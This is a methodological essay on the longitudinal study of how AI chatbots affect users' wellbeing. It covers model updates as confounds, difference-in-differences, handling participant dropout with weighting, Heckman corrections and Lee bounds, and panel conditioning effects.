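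The share of ratings that were thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If people gave as many thumbs up as before and the whole change came from missing complaints, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about 10%. That would raise the share of worrying conversations by about 11%, for example from 4.0% to 4.4%. This seems too little to explain an increase that the researchers describe as sharp, although the people who give thumbs up may also have changed.

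The case for the model as a cause rests on timing, since the increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The researchers doubt that the new models were the only cause, because the increase built up over several months instead of jumping on the release date. But the gradual rise is fairly weak evidence against the models as a cause, since users may take months to discover what a new model will go along with.

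Signs of vulnerability in users, such as acute distress or isolation, increased more than any other warning sign the researchers tracked. They think it unlikely that people in general became that much more vulnerable within a year. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

To narrow down the cause of the rise, researchers could send the same saved user messages to the old and new models. Any difference in the replies would then come from the model. They could also classify only the first message in each conversation, which the user writes before the AI has replied. A rise in worrying first messages would suggest that the users had changed, or the mix of people who rate conversations had. To tell which, Anthropic would need to classify a random sample of all conversations every month, and it could then delete the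 text and keep only the scores. Without these checks, researchers can conclude that the conversations people rated became more worrying, but not that Claude became worse for its users.

### When the AI changes between waves

A company may update its AI between two surveys of the same panel. On 6–7 August 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). A panel that surveyed ChatGPT users in July and September would have measured their reactions to two different products. OpenAI later made GPT-4o available again after protests, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. Some participants could have switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and back between the two surveys.

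Kirk and colleagues provide the best available measurement of how much AI models change over time. They gave 100 models the same 100 test prompts, had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and found that scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). At that rate, an AI would become about 1.9 points more relationship-seeking during a two-year study of its effects.

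The trend describes the market as a whole, and a particular update can make an assistant colder. Users reportedly found GPT-5 colder than the model it replaced. Researchers therefore can't correct for updates by assuming that the assistant in their study became 0.95 points warmer each year.

Changes in the AI can also hide changes in the users. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people gradually tired of the relationship-seeking versions. Suppose that, over a year, users' enjoyment of an assistant falls by 5 points as the novelty wears off, but an update raises it by 5. A panel would show no change, and researchers might conclude that the assistant's appeal doesn't fade.

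Zhang and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's update records, so they could not determine whether it changed during their study. Because each of their two surveys took many months to collect, a list of update dates would have let them compare people who had an update between their two surveys with people who did not. Without that list, they could not separate any effect of an update from the users' own development.

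### Separating changes in the AI from changes in its users

The easiest precaution is to record the model version at every session, meaning the AI model and its settings, including any hidden instructions from the company and whether the AI remembers earlier conversations. The company has this information. Outside researchers could get some of it from a browser extension, or they could provide the AI through their own website and control the version. The date alone isn't enough to identify the version, because people use different models at the same time. In the week that Sharma and colleagues studied, only about 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

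An AI can also change while its version name stays the same. The deployed agent in *Reliability of AI Agents* performed differently at times when its developers had recorded no release. Researchers should therefore also run a fixed set of test prompts at every wave, using participants' settings. They should run each prompt repeatedly, because an AI can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose the share of replies that flatter the user rises from 20% to 25%. With 100 replies per wave, the margin of error on the change is about ±12 percentage points, so researchers would probably miss it. Running each of 100 prompts 20 times per wave reduces the margin to less than ±3 points. Researchers should save the replies so that one scorer can mark all the waves together, since AI scorers also change.

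Test prompts don't capture everything that users notice. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes that people with a long relationship with an AI judge whether an updated version is still the same companion, and may give extra weight to shared history and to how it responds to them in particular. This is a theory about future robots that draws partly on evidence about chatbots, and nobody has tested it directly over several years. If it is right, an updated model could pass every standard prompt and still seem like a stranger to someone who has talked to its predecessor every night for a year. Asking users in a short survey after each update whether the AI still feels like the same one would help detect this.

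Researchers cannot tell how a change to an AI affected people from a record of the change alone, even a perfect one. If an assistant began responding more warmly in June and its users were lonelier in August, the loneliness may have had other causes. Keeping a randomly chosen group on the unchanged model addresses this directly, because both groups experience the same season and the same outside events.

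Freezing the model for participants requires the company to keep running an old version, and some users will resent missing the new one or will try it elsewhere. Withholding an update that fixes a serious safety problem would also be wrong. Researchers who use a model they can run themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama-3.1-70B, can freeze it for as long as they like, but after two years they would be studying an AI that few people would still choose.

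Staggering the update is easier to justify, because everyone gets it eventually. The company randomly assigns users to receive it in, say, March, June or September, and compares those who have it with those still waiting. Many companies already release updates to a fraction of their users first, so they would only need to choose that fraction at random and let researchers survey both groups.

When an update's release is staggered, analysts should compare users who have received it only with users who have not yet received it. Suppose that an update makes users 2 points lonelier for every month they have it, and that one group gets it at the start of March and another at the start of May. During May, the early group's loneliness rises from 4 points above normal to 6, and the late group's rises from 0 to 2. An analyst who used the early group as the comparison for the late one would find no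 effect, because both rose by 2 points. Once everyone has the update, no valid comparison group remains, so analysts can't use the staggered release to measure how the effects develop after that.

### A difference-in-differences example

When a company updates the AI for only some users, but doesn't choose them at random, researchers can compare how much each group changed. For example, suppose a company updates its assistant in June for users in Canada but not in Australia. Researchers ask users in both countries to rate their approval of the assistant from 0 to 100, once in April and again in August.

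| | April | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (updated in June) | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Australia (not updated) | 64 | 63 | −1 |

Someone who looked only at August would see that Canadians rated the assistant 3 points higher, and might think the update had helped. Someone who looked only at Canada would blame it for a 4-point fall. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the updated group:

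effect = (66 − 70) − (63 − 64) = −4 − (−1) = −3.

This removes lasting differences between the countries, such as Canadians' higher initial ratings. It also removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as bad publicity about AI.

The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the update, the average in Canada would have changed by the same amount as the average in Australia. Here that means a fall of 1 point, from 70 to 69. The groups don't have to start at the same level. The assumption may not hold here, because August is the summer holiday season in Canada and winter in Australia. If Canadians' ratings would have dropped to 67 anyway because they needed the assistant less on holiday, the update's effect is 66 − 67 = −1, not the estimated −3.

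Researchers can't test the assumption directly because they can't observe Canada in August without the update. They can check whether the two countries moved together in earlier waves, ideally including the previous summer. If they did, the assumption is more believable, although something else may still have happened in Canada in June. Random assignment makes the trends parallel on average, which is the main reason to use an unchanged group or a staggered release.

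### Updates as natural experiments

Some updates are sudden enough that researchers can learn from them without the company's help. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such updates. In the first, in February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The second was the switch to GPT-5. The researchers analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to the two products, covering the 30 days before and after each update.

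| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | 20% | 33% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone". About 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health.

A slow trend can't easily explain such a sudden change, and coincidence is unlikely because the same pattern appeared in two products more than two years apart. The Replika update provides clearer evidence, because pressure from a regulator seems to have prompted it and many users had no warning. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, and because it then brought back GPT-4o, the later posts may express relief as well as loss.

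The percentages are shares of posts, though, so the negative share may have risen because unhappy people posted more. Out of 1,000 posts about Replika before the update, 130 would have been negative. If the users who wrote those 130 posted about four times as often afterward, and the other 870 posts stayed the same, there would be about 530 negative posts, or 38% of the total. De Freitas notes that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and expects them to react more strongly than the average person. Following the same people's posts before and after the update would show how many had become more negative.

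Adding a comparison group would turn the study into a difference-in-differences design. Suppose that, over the same 60 days, the share of negative posts about an unchanged chatbot rose from 18% to 21%. The estimated effect of the GPT-5 update would then be 13 − 3 = 10 percentage points. The comparison would be less useful if disappointed ChatGPT users moved to the other chatbot and complained about it.

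Thirty days is also too short to tell whether the distress lasted, or whether the new model served people better once they got used to it. The result shows how people react to losing a familiar AI. That reaction is one downside of an update, but it isn't enough to tell whether the update was a mistake.

### Reddit posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; CHI 2026) studied people who started using an AI companion. It identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and compared their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. The three comparison groups were people who posted in communities for chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI.

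Replika users differed from the comparison groups from the start, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from their earlier posts, including how often they posted, the words they used and how often they seemed lonely or depressed. They then grouped people with similar probabilities and made comparisons within each group. This left 1,984 Replika users, between 5,849 and 6,770 people in two of the comparison groups, and 5,657 in the voice assistant group. The largest imbalance fell from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just under the researchers' limit of 0.25.

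After the first Replika post, the share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points relative to the comparison groups. The share with signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also wrote more about other people. The increases in signs of loneliness and suicidal thoughts appeared in all three comparisons, so a fluke in one group is unlikely to explain them.

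The conclusion that Replika made people lonelier is based mostly on changes in the comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues report an average change in loneliness of just 0.03 among Replika users, against −0.43, −0.47 and −0.30 in the other groups. Replika users seemed about as lonely as before, while the other groups seemed to become less lonely. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming that Replika users would otherwise have improved as much as the others did. The researchers say they checked for parallel trends and found support for them.

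The matching might have broken the parallel-trends assumption. Suppose that Replika users write 10 lonely posts per 1,000 every year, while other people average 4. Researchers match the Replika users with other people who wrote 10 in the first year. Some of those people were having an unusually bad year, and the next year the matched group falls back to 7. Difference-in-differences then gives (10 − 10) − (7 − 10) = +3, even if Replika had no effect on anyone. The results for posting frequency also suggest that the trends were not all parallel. Replika users' posting fell relative to the chatbot group and the group without AI, but rose relative to the voice assistant group.

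People may also take up Replika at a bad time. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to them during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. A breakup the week before someone's first post could affect their posts for months, but matching wouldn't correct for it because it would barely affect their average for the previous year.

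The starting date is also unreliable, because it is the date of someone's first post in a Replika community, and they may have used the app for a year by then. Posts after that date may sound lonelier partly because they include posts from the community, where people discuss loneliness. The researchers also searched for Replika users in posts from January 2023 onwards, a month before the app removed erotic roleplay. Some people probably first posted to protest the change, which would mix the effect of having a companion with the effect of losing part of one. Repeating the analysis without anyone who first posted in the weeks after the update would show how much this affects the results.

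## People who leave the study

Usage logs stop when someone quits an AI, and a Reddit history stops when someone loses interest in posting. A survey can still collect data from those people, but only if they answer it. Most of the Character.AI users in the panel run by Zhang and colleagues did not answer the second survey.

Two workplace studies kept far more of their participants. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 23 staff of Chinese science museums about AI every year from 2023 to 2026. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) surveyed employees of North Carolina's transport department before and after an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software.

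| Study | Length | Took part | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's survey of Claude users | 6 months | 2,192 | 624 | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | 2,149 | 979 (all four surveys) | 46% |
| Shoghli and colleagues | 8 weeks | 175 | 133 | 76% |
| Suh and colleagues | 12 months | 149 | 114 | 77% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 weeks | 625 | 500 | 80% |
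| Meng and colleagues | 3 years | 23 | 19 | 83% |

Dropout depends surprisingly little on the length of a study. The figure for Suh and colleagues understates dropout, though, because their 149 people had already finished a five-week experiment that about a quarter of participants had left early. Their survey a year later reached only about 57% of the people who started the experiment.

A large loss does not necessarily bias the results, and a small one can. It depends on who left and why.

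### Three kinds of missing data

Answers are "missing completely at random" if leaving has nothing to do with the person. For example, a faulty mail server might lose a random tenth of the invitations. The remaining people are then a smaller version of the original panel, and the researchers lose only precision.

Answers are confusingly called "missing at random" if leaving depends only on things the researchers have recorded. Suppose heavy users of an AI leave more often than light users, but among people who used it equally at the first survey, those who have since become lonelier are no more likely to leave than the others. Researchers can correct for these departures because they recorded how much each person used the AI.

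Answers are "missing not at random" if leaving depends on the answer a person would have given, even among people whose records look the same. For example, someone who has become lonelier since March may ignore the September survey because of the loneliness.

*Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (Deng, Hillygus and colleagues, 2013) explains that researchers cannot tell from the panel alone which of these they are dealing with. Suppose that 100 people rate an assistant 7 out of 10 in March, and the 50 who answer again in September still rate it 7. The other 50 might now rate it 7 or 3, and the researchers would have the same data in both cases.

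In the transport study, Shoghli and colleagues compared the first-survey scores of the 133 people who stayed with those of the 42 who left, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that dropout was largely random. But 42 people are too few to support that conclusion. On average, the leavers had expected Copilot to be 0.15 points more useful on a five-point scale than the stayers had, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 points less useful to 0.37 points more. The study's main finding was a fall of 0.23 points in perceived usefulness, so the researchers could not rule out a difference between the two groups larger than the effect they were studying.

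Even if the people who left and the people who stayed had scored the same at the start, the departures could still have biased the results. An employee who decided in week three that Copilot was useless might have skipped the survey in week eight, and nothing in their answers from before the trial would have predicted that.

### Leaving the study and giving up the AI

Leaving a study is different from giving up the AI, and a person can do one without the other. Researchers who confuse the two lose some of their most useful information. For example, they may never learn that someone quit a chatbot because it made them miserable.

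In their main analysis, Zhang and colleagues included the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, and set their later scores for intensity of use, companionship use and openness with chatbots to zero. This makes sense for intensity but is odder for openness, which was measured by asking how easy people found it to confide in a chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who confided easily and then stopped using chatbots is scored as less open than the most guarded person still using them.

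The researchers also repeated the analysis with only the 331 continuing users and got consistent results. That is reassuring about the zeros, but these users liked chatbots enough to stay. People who had used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely at the start had nearly twice the odds of still using them a year later. Nobody knows how many of the 743 people who never answered had also quit.

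Researchers can keep measuring outcomes such as loneliness after someone stops using the assistant, because these outcomes apply to current and former users alike. Satisfaction with the assistant applies only to current users, so a study that measures nothing else can't follow the people who left because they were dissatisfied.

### What household panels learned

The longest records of dropout come from panels that have surveyed the same families for decades. *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data* (Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt, 1998) examines the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began in 1968 with about 18,000 people in some 4,800 American families. The panel lost 12% of them in the first year, and then usually between 2.5% and 3.5% a year. By 1989 it had lost 51%, or about 44% leaving out the people who had died.

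Poorer and less settled people left more often. Among men who headed households, 52.5% of those who left had less than twelve years of schooling, compared with 31.5% of those who stayed. Leavers were also more likely to rent their homes and less likely to be married, and people whose earnings, marriages or addresses had changed a lot were especially likely to leave. But men with very high earnings also left more often than those with middling earnings.

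Despite this, the panel still looked roughly like the American population in 1989, when Fitzgerald and his co-authors compared it with a large government survey that draws new samples. This was partly because the recorded characteristics explained very little of who left, at most about 7% of the variation by one common measure. Also, many people left during a difficult period in their lives, and having a difficult period in 1968 did little to predict how someone would be doing twenty years later. The U.S. Census Bureau describes a similar pattern in several other American panels, which lost more people of lower social status without clear signs of serious distortion.

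This is less reassuring for AI panels, because the check requires an outside survey of the same population, and none exists for the wellbeing of, say, Character.AI users. Fitzgerald and colleagues also point out that such a comparison works only for facts about people at one date, not for changes within the same person. A panel that loses people with unstable earnings could match the country's average income every year and still understate how much individual incomes change. AI panels exist mainly to measure change, and some lose more people in a year than the income study lost in two decades.

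The income study lost the most participants right after the first interview, so money spent on keeping people probably does the most good before the second wave. Its staff followed people who moved out and formed new households, but before the early 1990s they did not try to win back those who had dropped out, and very few returned. Fitzgerald's team suggest thinking of participants as weighing the value of taking part, which payments raise, against the trouble, which good interviewers reduce.

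### Why most of the Character.AI panel disappeared

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, paying $4 for the first survey and offering $10 for the second. When the follow-up began, 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific. Of the roughly 478 people who could still be reached, 439 answered, or about 92%, so payment was apparently not the main problem.

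Most of the loss therefore came from losing contact, and few people who could have answered declined. The researchers had collected no identifying information, in line with Prolific's policies, so they had no other way to find anyone. A team planning a multi-year study should recruit through a channel that lets it keep in touch with participants, with their permission. The museum researchers started from their own professional networks, asked for a commitment to several rounds, and sent the same interviewer each year. They paid only about $4 an interview, but their approach would be hard to extend to thousands of people.

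People who left Prolific differed from those who came back, including in their chatbot use. A person who had used chatbots one standard deviation more intensely at the start had about 37% lower odds of returning, and one standard deviation of higher wellbeing went with 27% lower odds. Men returned less often, while single people returned more often, which raised the single share of the sample from 41% to 52%. The strongest predictor of returning was the number of Prolific tasks a person had completed successfully, and one standard deviation more went with double the odds.

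These differences distort simple averages. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who answered the second a year later. Happier people were less likely to return, so the average would have dropped somewhat even if no one's satisfaction had changed. The researchers avoid this problem in their main models by taking each person's earlier wellbeing into account.

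### Weighting the people who remain

Inverse-probability weighting is the most common correction. Researchers estimate each person's probability of returning from what they recorded earlier, and then count each returner

weight = 1 ÷ probability of returning

times. Someone with a 25% chance of returning counts four times, standing in for three similar people who left.

Suppose that a panel starts with 500 heavy users, whose wellbeing falls by 0.4 points over the year, and 500 light users, whose wellbeing stays the same. The true average change is −0.20. Only 25% of the heavy users return, compared with 50% of the light users:

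| | Started | Returned | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 125 | −0.4 | 4 |
| Light users | 500 | 250 | 0 | 2 |

Without weights, the average change among the 375 returners is 125 × (−0.4) ÷ 375, or about −0.13. Weighting counts the 125 heavy users as 500 people and the 250 light users as 500, which gives the correct average of −0.20.

This worked because the heavy users who returned were typical of heavy users. Now suppose that half of the heavy users got worse by 0.8 points and the other half did not change, so their average change is still −0.4. Only 10% of the 250 who got worse return, compared with 40% of the 250 who did not. The average change among these 125 returners (25 + 100) is only −0.16, and the weighted estimate for the whole panel is −0.08, less than half of the true fall. The same number of heavy users returned in both examples, so the researchers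 would choose the same weights and have no sign that anything was wrong.

Better records make this failure less likely. Deng and colleagues warn that weights based only on demographics are unlikely to be adequate. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommend including earlier values of the outcome, such as loneliness at previous waves, but these can't capture a shock that happens just as someone leaves. AI companies have an unusual advantage because, with participants' consent, they could check their usage logs to see whether people who ignored the second survey had also sharply reduced their use, and include that in the weights.

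Weighting cannot correct for the loss of a group whose members have all left the study. The museum panel began with two collection researchers, and both had left by the third round of interviews. One of them had been among the strongest opponents of AI in 2023. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that losing these two may explain part of the apparent softening of attitudes in later years. Dropout does not explain all of it, because some of the people who stayed changed their minds. A museum director who rejected AI in 2023 described its contribution as undeniable two years later.

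### The Heckman correction

Zhang and colleagues used a correction designed for dropout that depends on things nobody recorded. The economist James Heckman developed it in the 1970s. It starts with an equation that predicts who returns, which gives each person a score z and a probability of returning Φ(z). The researchers then calculate

λ = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z),

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z, and add λ to the equation for wellbeing as if it were another characteristic of the person.

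A person with a 75% chance of returning has a λ of 0.42, and a person with a 25% chance has a λ of 1.27. If the second person does return, something the researchers didn't measure probably encouraged it, such as having a lot of empty evenings. If empty evenings also go with low wellbeing, returners with a higher λ will tend to have lower wellbeing. Including λ in the model separates this pattern from the link between chatbot use and wellbeing.

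To do this reliably, the method needs a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate connection with the outcome. Otherwise, λ is only a nonlinear function of characteristics already in the equation, and the correction depends entirely on the assumption that the unmeasured influences follow a bell curve. Zhang's team used the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which predicts returning very well. But people who do many paid online tasks may be short of work or spend long days alone at a computer, and either could directly affect their wellbeing and time with other people. If so, the correction could introduce a new error.

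Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for such a variable and gave up. They considered interviewers and payments, but the income study had assigned interviewers according to the families' characteristics and had raised payments only with inflation. An AI study could create the variable by offering a random half of the panel $10 for the next survey and the other half $30. The amount offered would affect who returned, but a payment that small is unlikely to change anyone's wellbeing a year later.

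### Recruiting new people for comparison

A refreshment sample consists of new people, drawn at random from the same population, who answer the same questions at the same time as a later wave of the panel. Researchers can use their answers to learn about the people who left.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 panel members return, and 300 of them are satisfied with their assistant. In the refreshment sample, 50% are satisfied. If that sample represents the same population as the original panel, about 500 of the original 1,000 should be satisfied too. The 500 who left must then include about 200 satisfied people, or 40%, compared with 60% of those who stayed.

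This gives the leavers' average but not their individual histories. The researchers still don't know whether the satisfied leavers were also satisfied at the start. To fill that gap, Deng and colleagues describe a model in which

log-odds of returning = a + b × first answer + c × second answer.

Assuming that answers are missing at random means setting c to zero. The refreshment sample lets researchers estimate c instead. In 500 simulated studies where c was not zero, the true strength of the link between the first and second answers was 0.70. The average estimate was 0.84 from a model that assumed answers were missing at random and 0.70 from the fuller model.

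The model assumes that the two answers influence leaving separately. This would be wrong if people left mainly because they had been satisfied and no longer were, which is a plausible reason to abandon a study of an AI product. *Closed-form estimation and inference for panels with attrition and refreshment samples* (Franguridi and Kosenkova, 2024) considers many existing assumptions implausible and proposes another that also simplifies the calculation. Every method of this kind still needs some assumption about why people leave. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) notes that the usual corrections also assume that taking part does not change people's answers.

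, the usual corrections also depend on taking part having no effect on people's answers.

The user base of an AI product changes quickly. The people using Character.AI in 2026 include many newcomers and exclude everyone who has quit, so they are the wrong comparison for a panel recruited in 2024. A refreshment sample would have to come from people who used the service in 2024, whether or not they still do. The company could draw this sample from its old account records, but outside researchers would have to rely on people's memory of when they started.

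### How different would the leavers have to be?

Researchers without a refreshment sample can still carry out a sensitivity analysis, in which they try out different assumptions about the missing people and see when the conclusion changes. Take the fall of 0.09 points in Claude users' sense of capability. If it describes the 28% who answered both surveys, the change for everyone in the first survey is

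0.28 × (−0.09) + 0.72 × leavers' change.

The overall change was zero if the leavers' sense of capability rose by 0.035 points. If it fell by 0.30 points, the overall fall was about 0.24 points. With so many people missing, a tiny difference between leavers and stayers could cancel the result, and a moderate one could more than double it.

Some analysts instead fill each gap with the person's last answer. This is a particularly bad idea in a study of change, because it assumes that nobody changed after leaving.

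### Bounds for an experiment with unequal dropout

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they may become less similar if people leave them at different rates. In the experiment that took AI away from ChatGPT users, 263 of the 306 people (85.9%) assigned to fourteen days without AI finished, compared with 237 of the 319 (74.3%) assigned to one day. The fourteen-day group was offered a much larger bonus for complying, which may explain the gap.

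In their main analysis, Zhao and colleagues assume that answers are missing at random. They also ran a weighted analysis and got similar results, but the weights depend on the same assumption, so the agreement does not test it.

Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, offers a method that allows for dropout related to the outcome. It requires monotonicity, which here means that anyone who would finish in the one-day group would also finish in the fourteen-day group. The fourteen-day finishers then consist of people who would have finished in either group, plus some extra people who finished only because of their assignment. The extra share is

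(85.9 − 74.3) ÷ 85.9 ≈ 13.5%,

or about 36 of the 263.

Researchers can't tell which 36 people these are, so they calculate the effect for the two extreme cases. They first remove the 36 loneliest people from the fourteen-day group and compare the rest with all the one-day finishers, which gives the largest possible reduction in loneliness. They then put those people back, remove the 36 least lonely, and compare again, which gives the smallest. Apart from sampling error, the true effect on people who would have finished in either group lies between the two results.

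The unequal dropout alone is enough to leave the direction of the effect uncertain. A rough calculation assumes that the finishers' changes in loneliness follow a bell curve, that loneliness before and after the experiment correlates at 0.8, and that the simple difference between the groups is the reported −0.10 standard deviations. Removing 13.5% from one end of the curve then shifts the average by about 0.16, so the bounds run from about −0.26 to +0.06. Giving up AI might have reduced loneliness by much more than the main estimate, or not at all. These bounds are extreme cases, and the truth is probably nearer the middle.

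The width of the bounds depends more on the difference in dropout between the groups than on total dropout. Lee developed the method for a trial of an American job-training programme, where researchers could observe wages only for people who had jobs. Ninety weeks after the trial began, wages were missing for about 54% of people, but the rates in the two groups were so similar that the programme's estimated effect on wages lay between 4.2% and 4.3%. An AI experiment that kept 60% of each group could therefore produce tighter bounds than an experiment that kept 86% of one group and 74% of the other.

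Monotonicity is hard to defend for the ChatGPT experiment. The larger bonus gave people a reason to stay, but having to go two weeks without AI, rather than one day, gave some people a reason to leave. If both kinds of people exist, researchers have to trim both groups, and under the same rough assumptions the bounds widen to about −0.6 to +0.4. These bounds apply only to people who would have finished the study in either group. They exclude people who would quit rather than go two weeks without AI, who may be the people whose lives would have changed most.

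## How being surveyed changes people

Answering a survey can change what people later do or say, an effect called panel conditioning. It can make results misleading even if no one drops out of the panel. If researchers ask people every three months whether they depend too much on a chatbot, some may start to worry and use it less. The panel would then show dependence falling, even though it hadn't changed among users outside the study.

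### Why answers change

In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012) argue that social scientists should worry more than they do about panel conditioning, the way being surveyed changes people or their answers. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022), drawing on Struminskaya and Bosnjak's review *Panel Conditioning*, list three causes: reflection, the wish to give socially acceptable answers, and shortcuts that save effort.

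A survey question can make people think about something they had ignored. A participant who is asked whether AI has replaced conversations with friends may say no, and then notice over the next few weeks how often it does. Their answer in the next survey will be more accurate, but the difference between the two answers will look like a change in behaviour that never happened. The question may also prompt them to call their friends more, which is a real change, but one caused by the survey.

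People who are embarrassed by an answer may also change their behaviour or what they report. A survey alone can't show which has changed, but outside records sometimes can. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes an employment panel whose unemployed members increasingly reported joining government training and job schemes. Government records showed that they really had joined more.

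People learn how a survey works, and some start taking shortcuts. If answering yes to "Have you used an AI companion this month?" leads to twenty more questions, some users will answer no by the third wave, and it will look as if they have quit using companions. Others become careless and rush, or give the same answer to every question in a list. But practice can also make people more careful, help them understand the questions better, and lead them to trust the researchers with more sensitive information.

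People also remember what they said before, and may want to seem consistent or to tell a sensible story about how they have changed. In the Chinese museum study, the director who had rejected AI in 2023 began one answer in 2024 with "My view is basically the same as last year". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the annual interviews may have led staff to pay more attention to AI, rehearse their accounts of change, or present a coherent story of growth. The researchers kept the same questions, did not share them in advance, and had the interviewer stay neutral, but people who expect a yearly interview about AI may still follow the subject more closely. Interviewing some new staff in 2026 would have helped show whether attitudes had also softened among people who had never taken part.

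### How large the effects are

Halpern-Manners (2013), in a dissertation that is also called *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, studied the General Social Survey, a major survey of American attitudes. He compared 1,536 people who were answering it for the second time in 2008 with 1,581 who were answering for the first time. Of 297 questions, 35 showed a difference at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 15. Some of the clearest differences were:

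| | First interview | Second interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Refused to report their income | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Said sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| Said public assistance for black Americans was about right | 43.6% | 53.5% |

The fall in refusals suggests that people had come to trust the survey. The last difference is nearly ten points, which a researcher could easily mistake for a shift in public opinion. However, these are among the most extreme results from 297 comparisons, so they probably overstate the true effects.

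Halpern-Manners also ran an experiment with 7,654 members of an online panel, using four questions about whether they had ever been arrested, used marijuana, stolen something worth less than $50, or driven under the influence of alcohol. Each person answered two of the questions, chosen at random, and was sent all four either a month or a year later. After a month, people who had already answered the theft question were 4.5 percentage points more likely to admit to theft than people who had not. For drunk driving, the difference was 5.6 points. Answers about arrests and marijuana showed no clear difference after a month, and answers to all four questions showed none after a year.

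He suggests that the first survey reminded people of minor thefts and drunk driving, whereas people remember an arrest without help. The theft result was only borderline significant, as was the evidence that the effects were larger after a month than after a year. Long gaps between surveys don't guarantee that these effects will disappear, since they also appeared in the General Social Survey, where interviews were two years apart. Cornesse and colleagues also cite an experiment in which asking people about drugs and alcohol made them report less use a year later, so even the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

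Other experiments test whether asking people about a behaviour changes it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, with larger effects for behaviours that were easy or socially desirable. *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* describes another review, of health behaviours, that found an average effect of only 0.09 and signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Even an effect of 0.09 would matter in AI research, because giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness by about the same amount.

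The best evidence that extra surveys do little comes from Cornesse and colleagues. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they randomly assigned 5,598 members of a German online panel to take weekly surveys for 16 weeks on top of their usual survey every two months. Another 799 took only the usual surveys. The researchers then compared the two groups' answers to the usual surveys over the next year and a half. Of 112 tests, 21 showed significant differences, but only five still did after the researchers corrected for the number of tests and adjusted for demographics. Four of the five concerned COVID-19, the main topic of the weekly surveys. The extra surveys seem to have made people more concerned about the virus in general but less worried about catching it themselves.

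This is reassuring for researchers who add surveys to an established panel, but less so for those starting a new AI panel. The German participants had each received at least ten regular surveys before the experiment, so much of the conditioning may already have happened. The small control group also limited what the researchers could detect. By a rough calculation, they had an 80% chance, after the correction, of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than many of the effects AI studies look for.

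Being surveyed repeatedly may also change how people report their life satisfaction, a common outcome in AI studies. Halpern-Manners cites analyses of another German panel in which people were more likely to choose one of the top three points of the scale in their first interview than in later ones. A panel of AI users with the same pattern would show a fall in reported satisfaction after the first wave, even if the AI had no effect.

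### When the study changes how people use AI

Asking people about their dependence on AI could reduce it. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* describes a study in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later. This effect is unusually large, and questions generally do more to encourage healthy behaviour than to discourage risky behaviour. In the experiment that took AI away from ChatGPT users, both groups reported less problematic use at the final follow-up than at the start. The surveys may have contributed, but so may the break from AI, which lasted a day even in the control group. A group that answered only the final survey and took no break would have helped separate these explanations.

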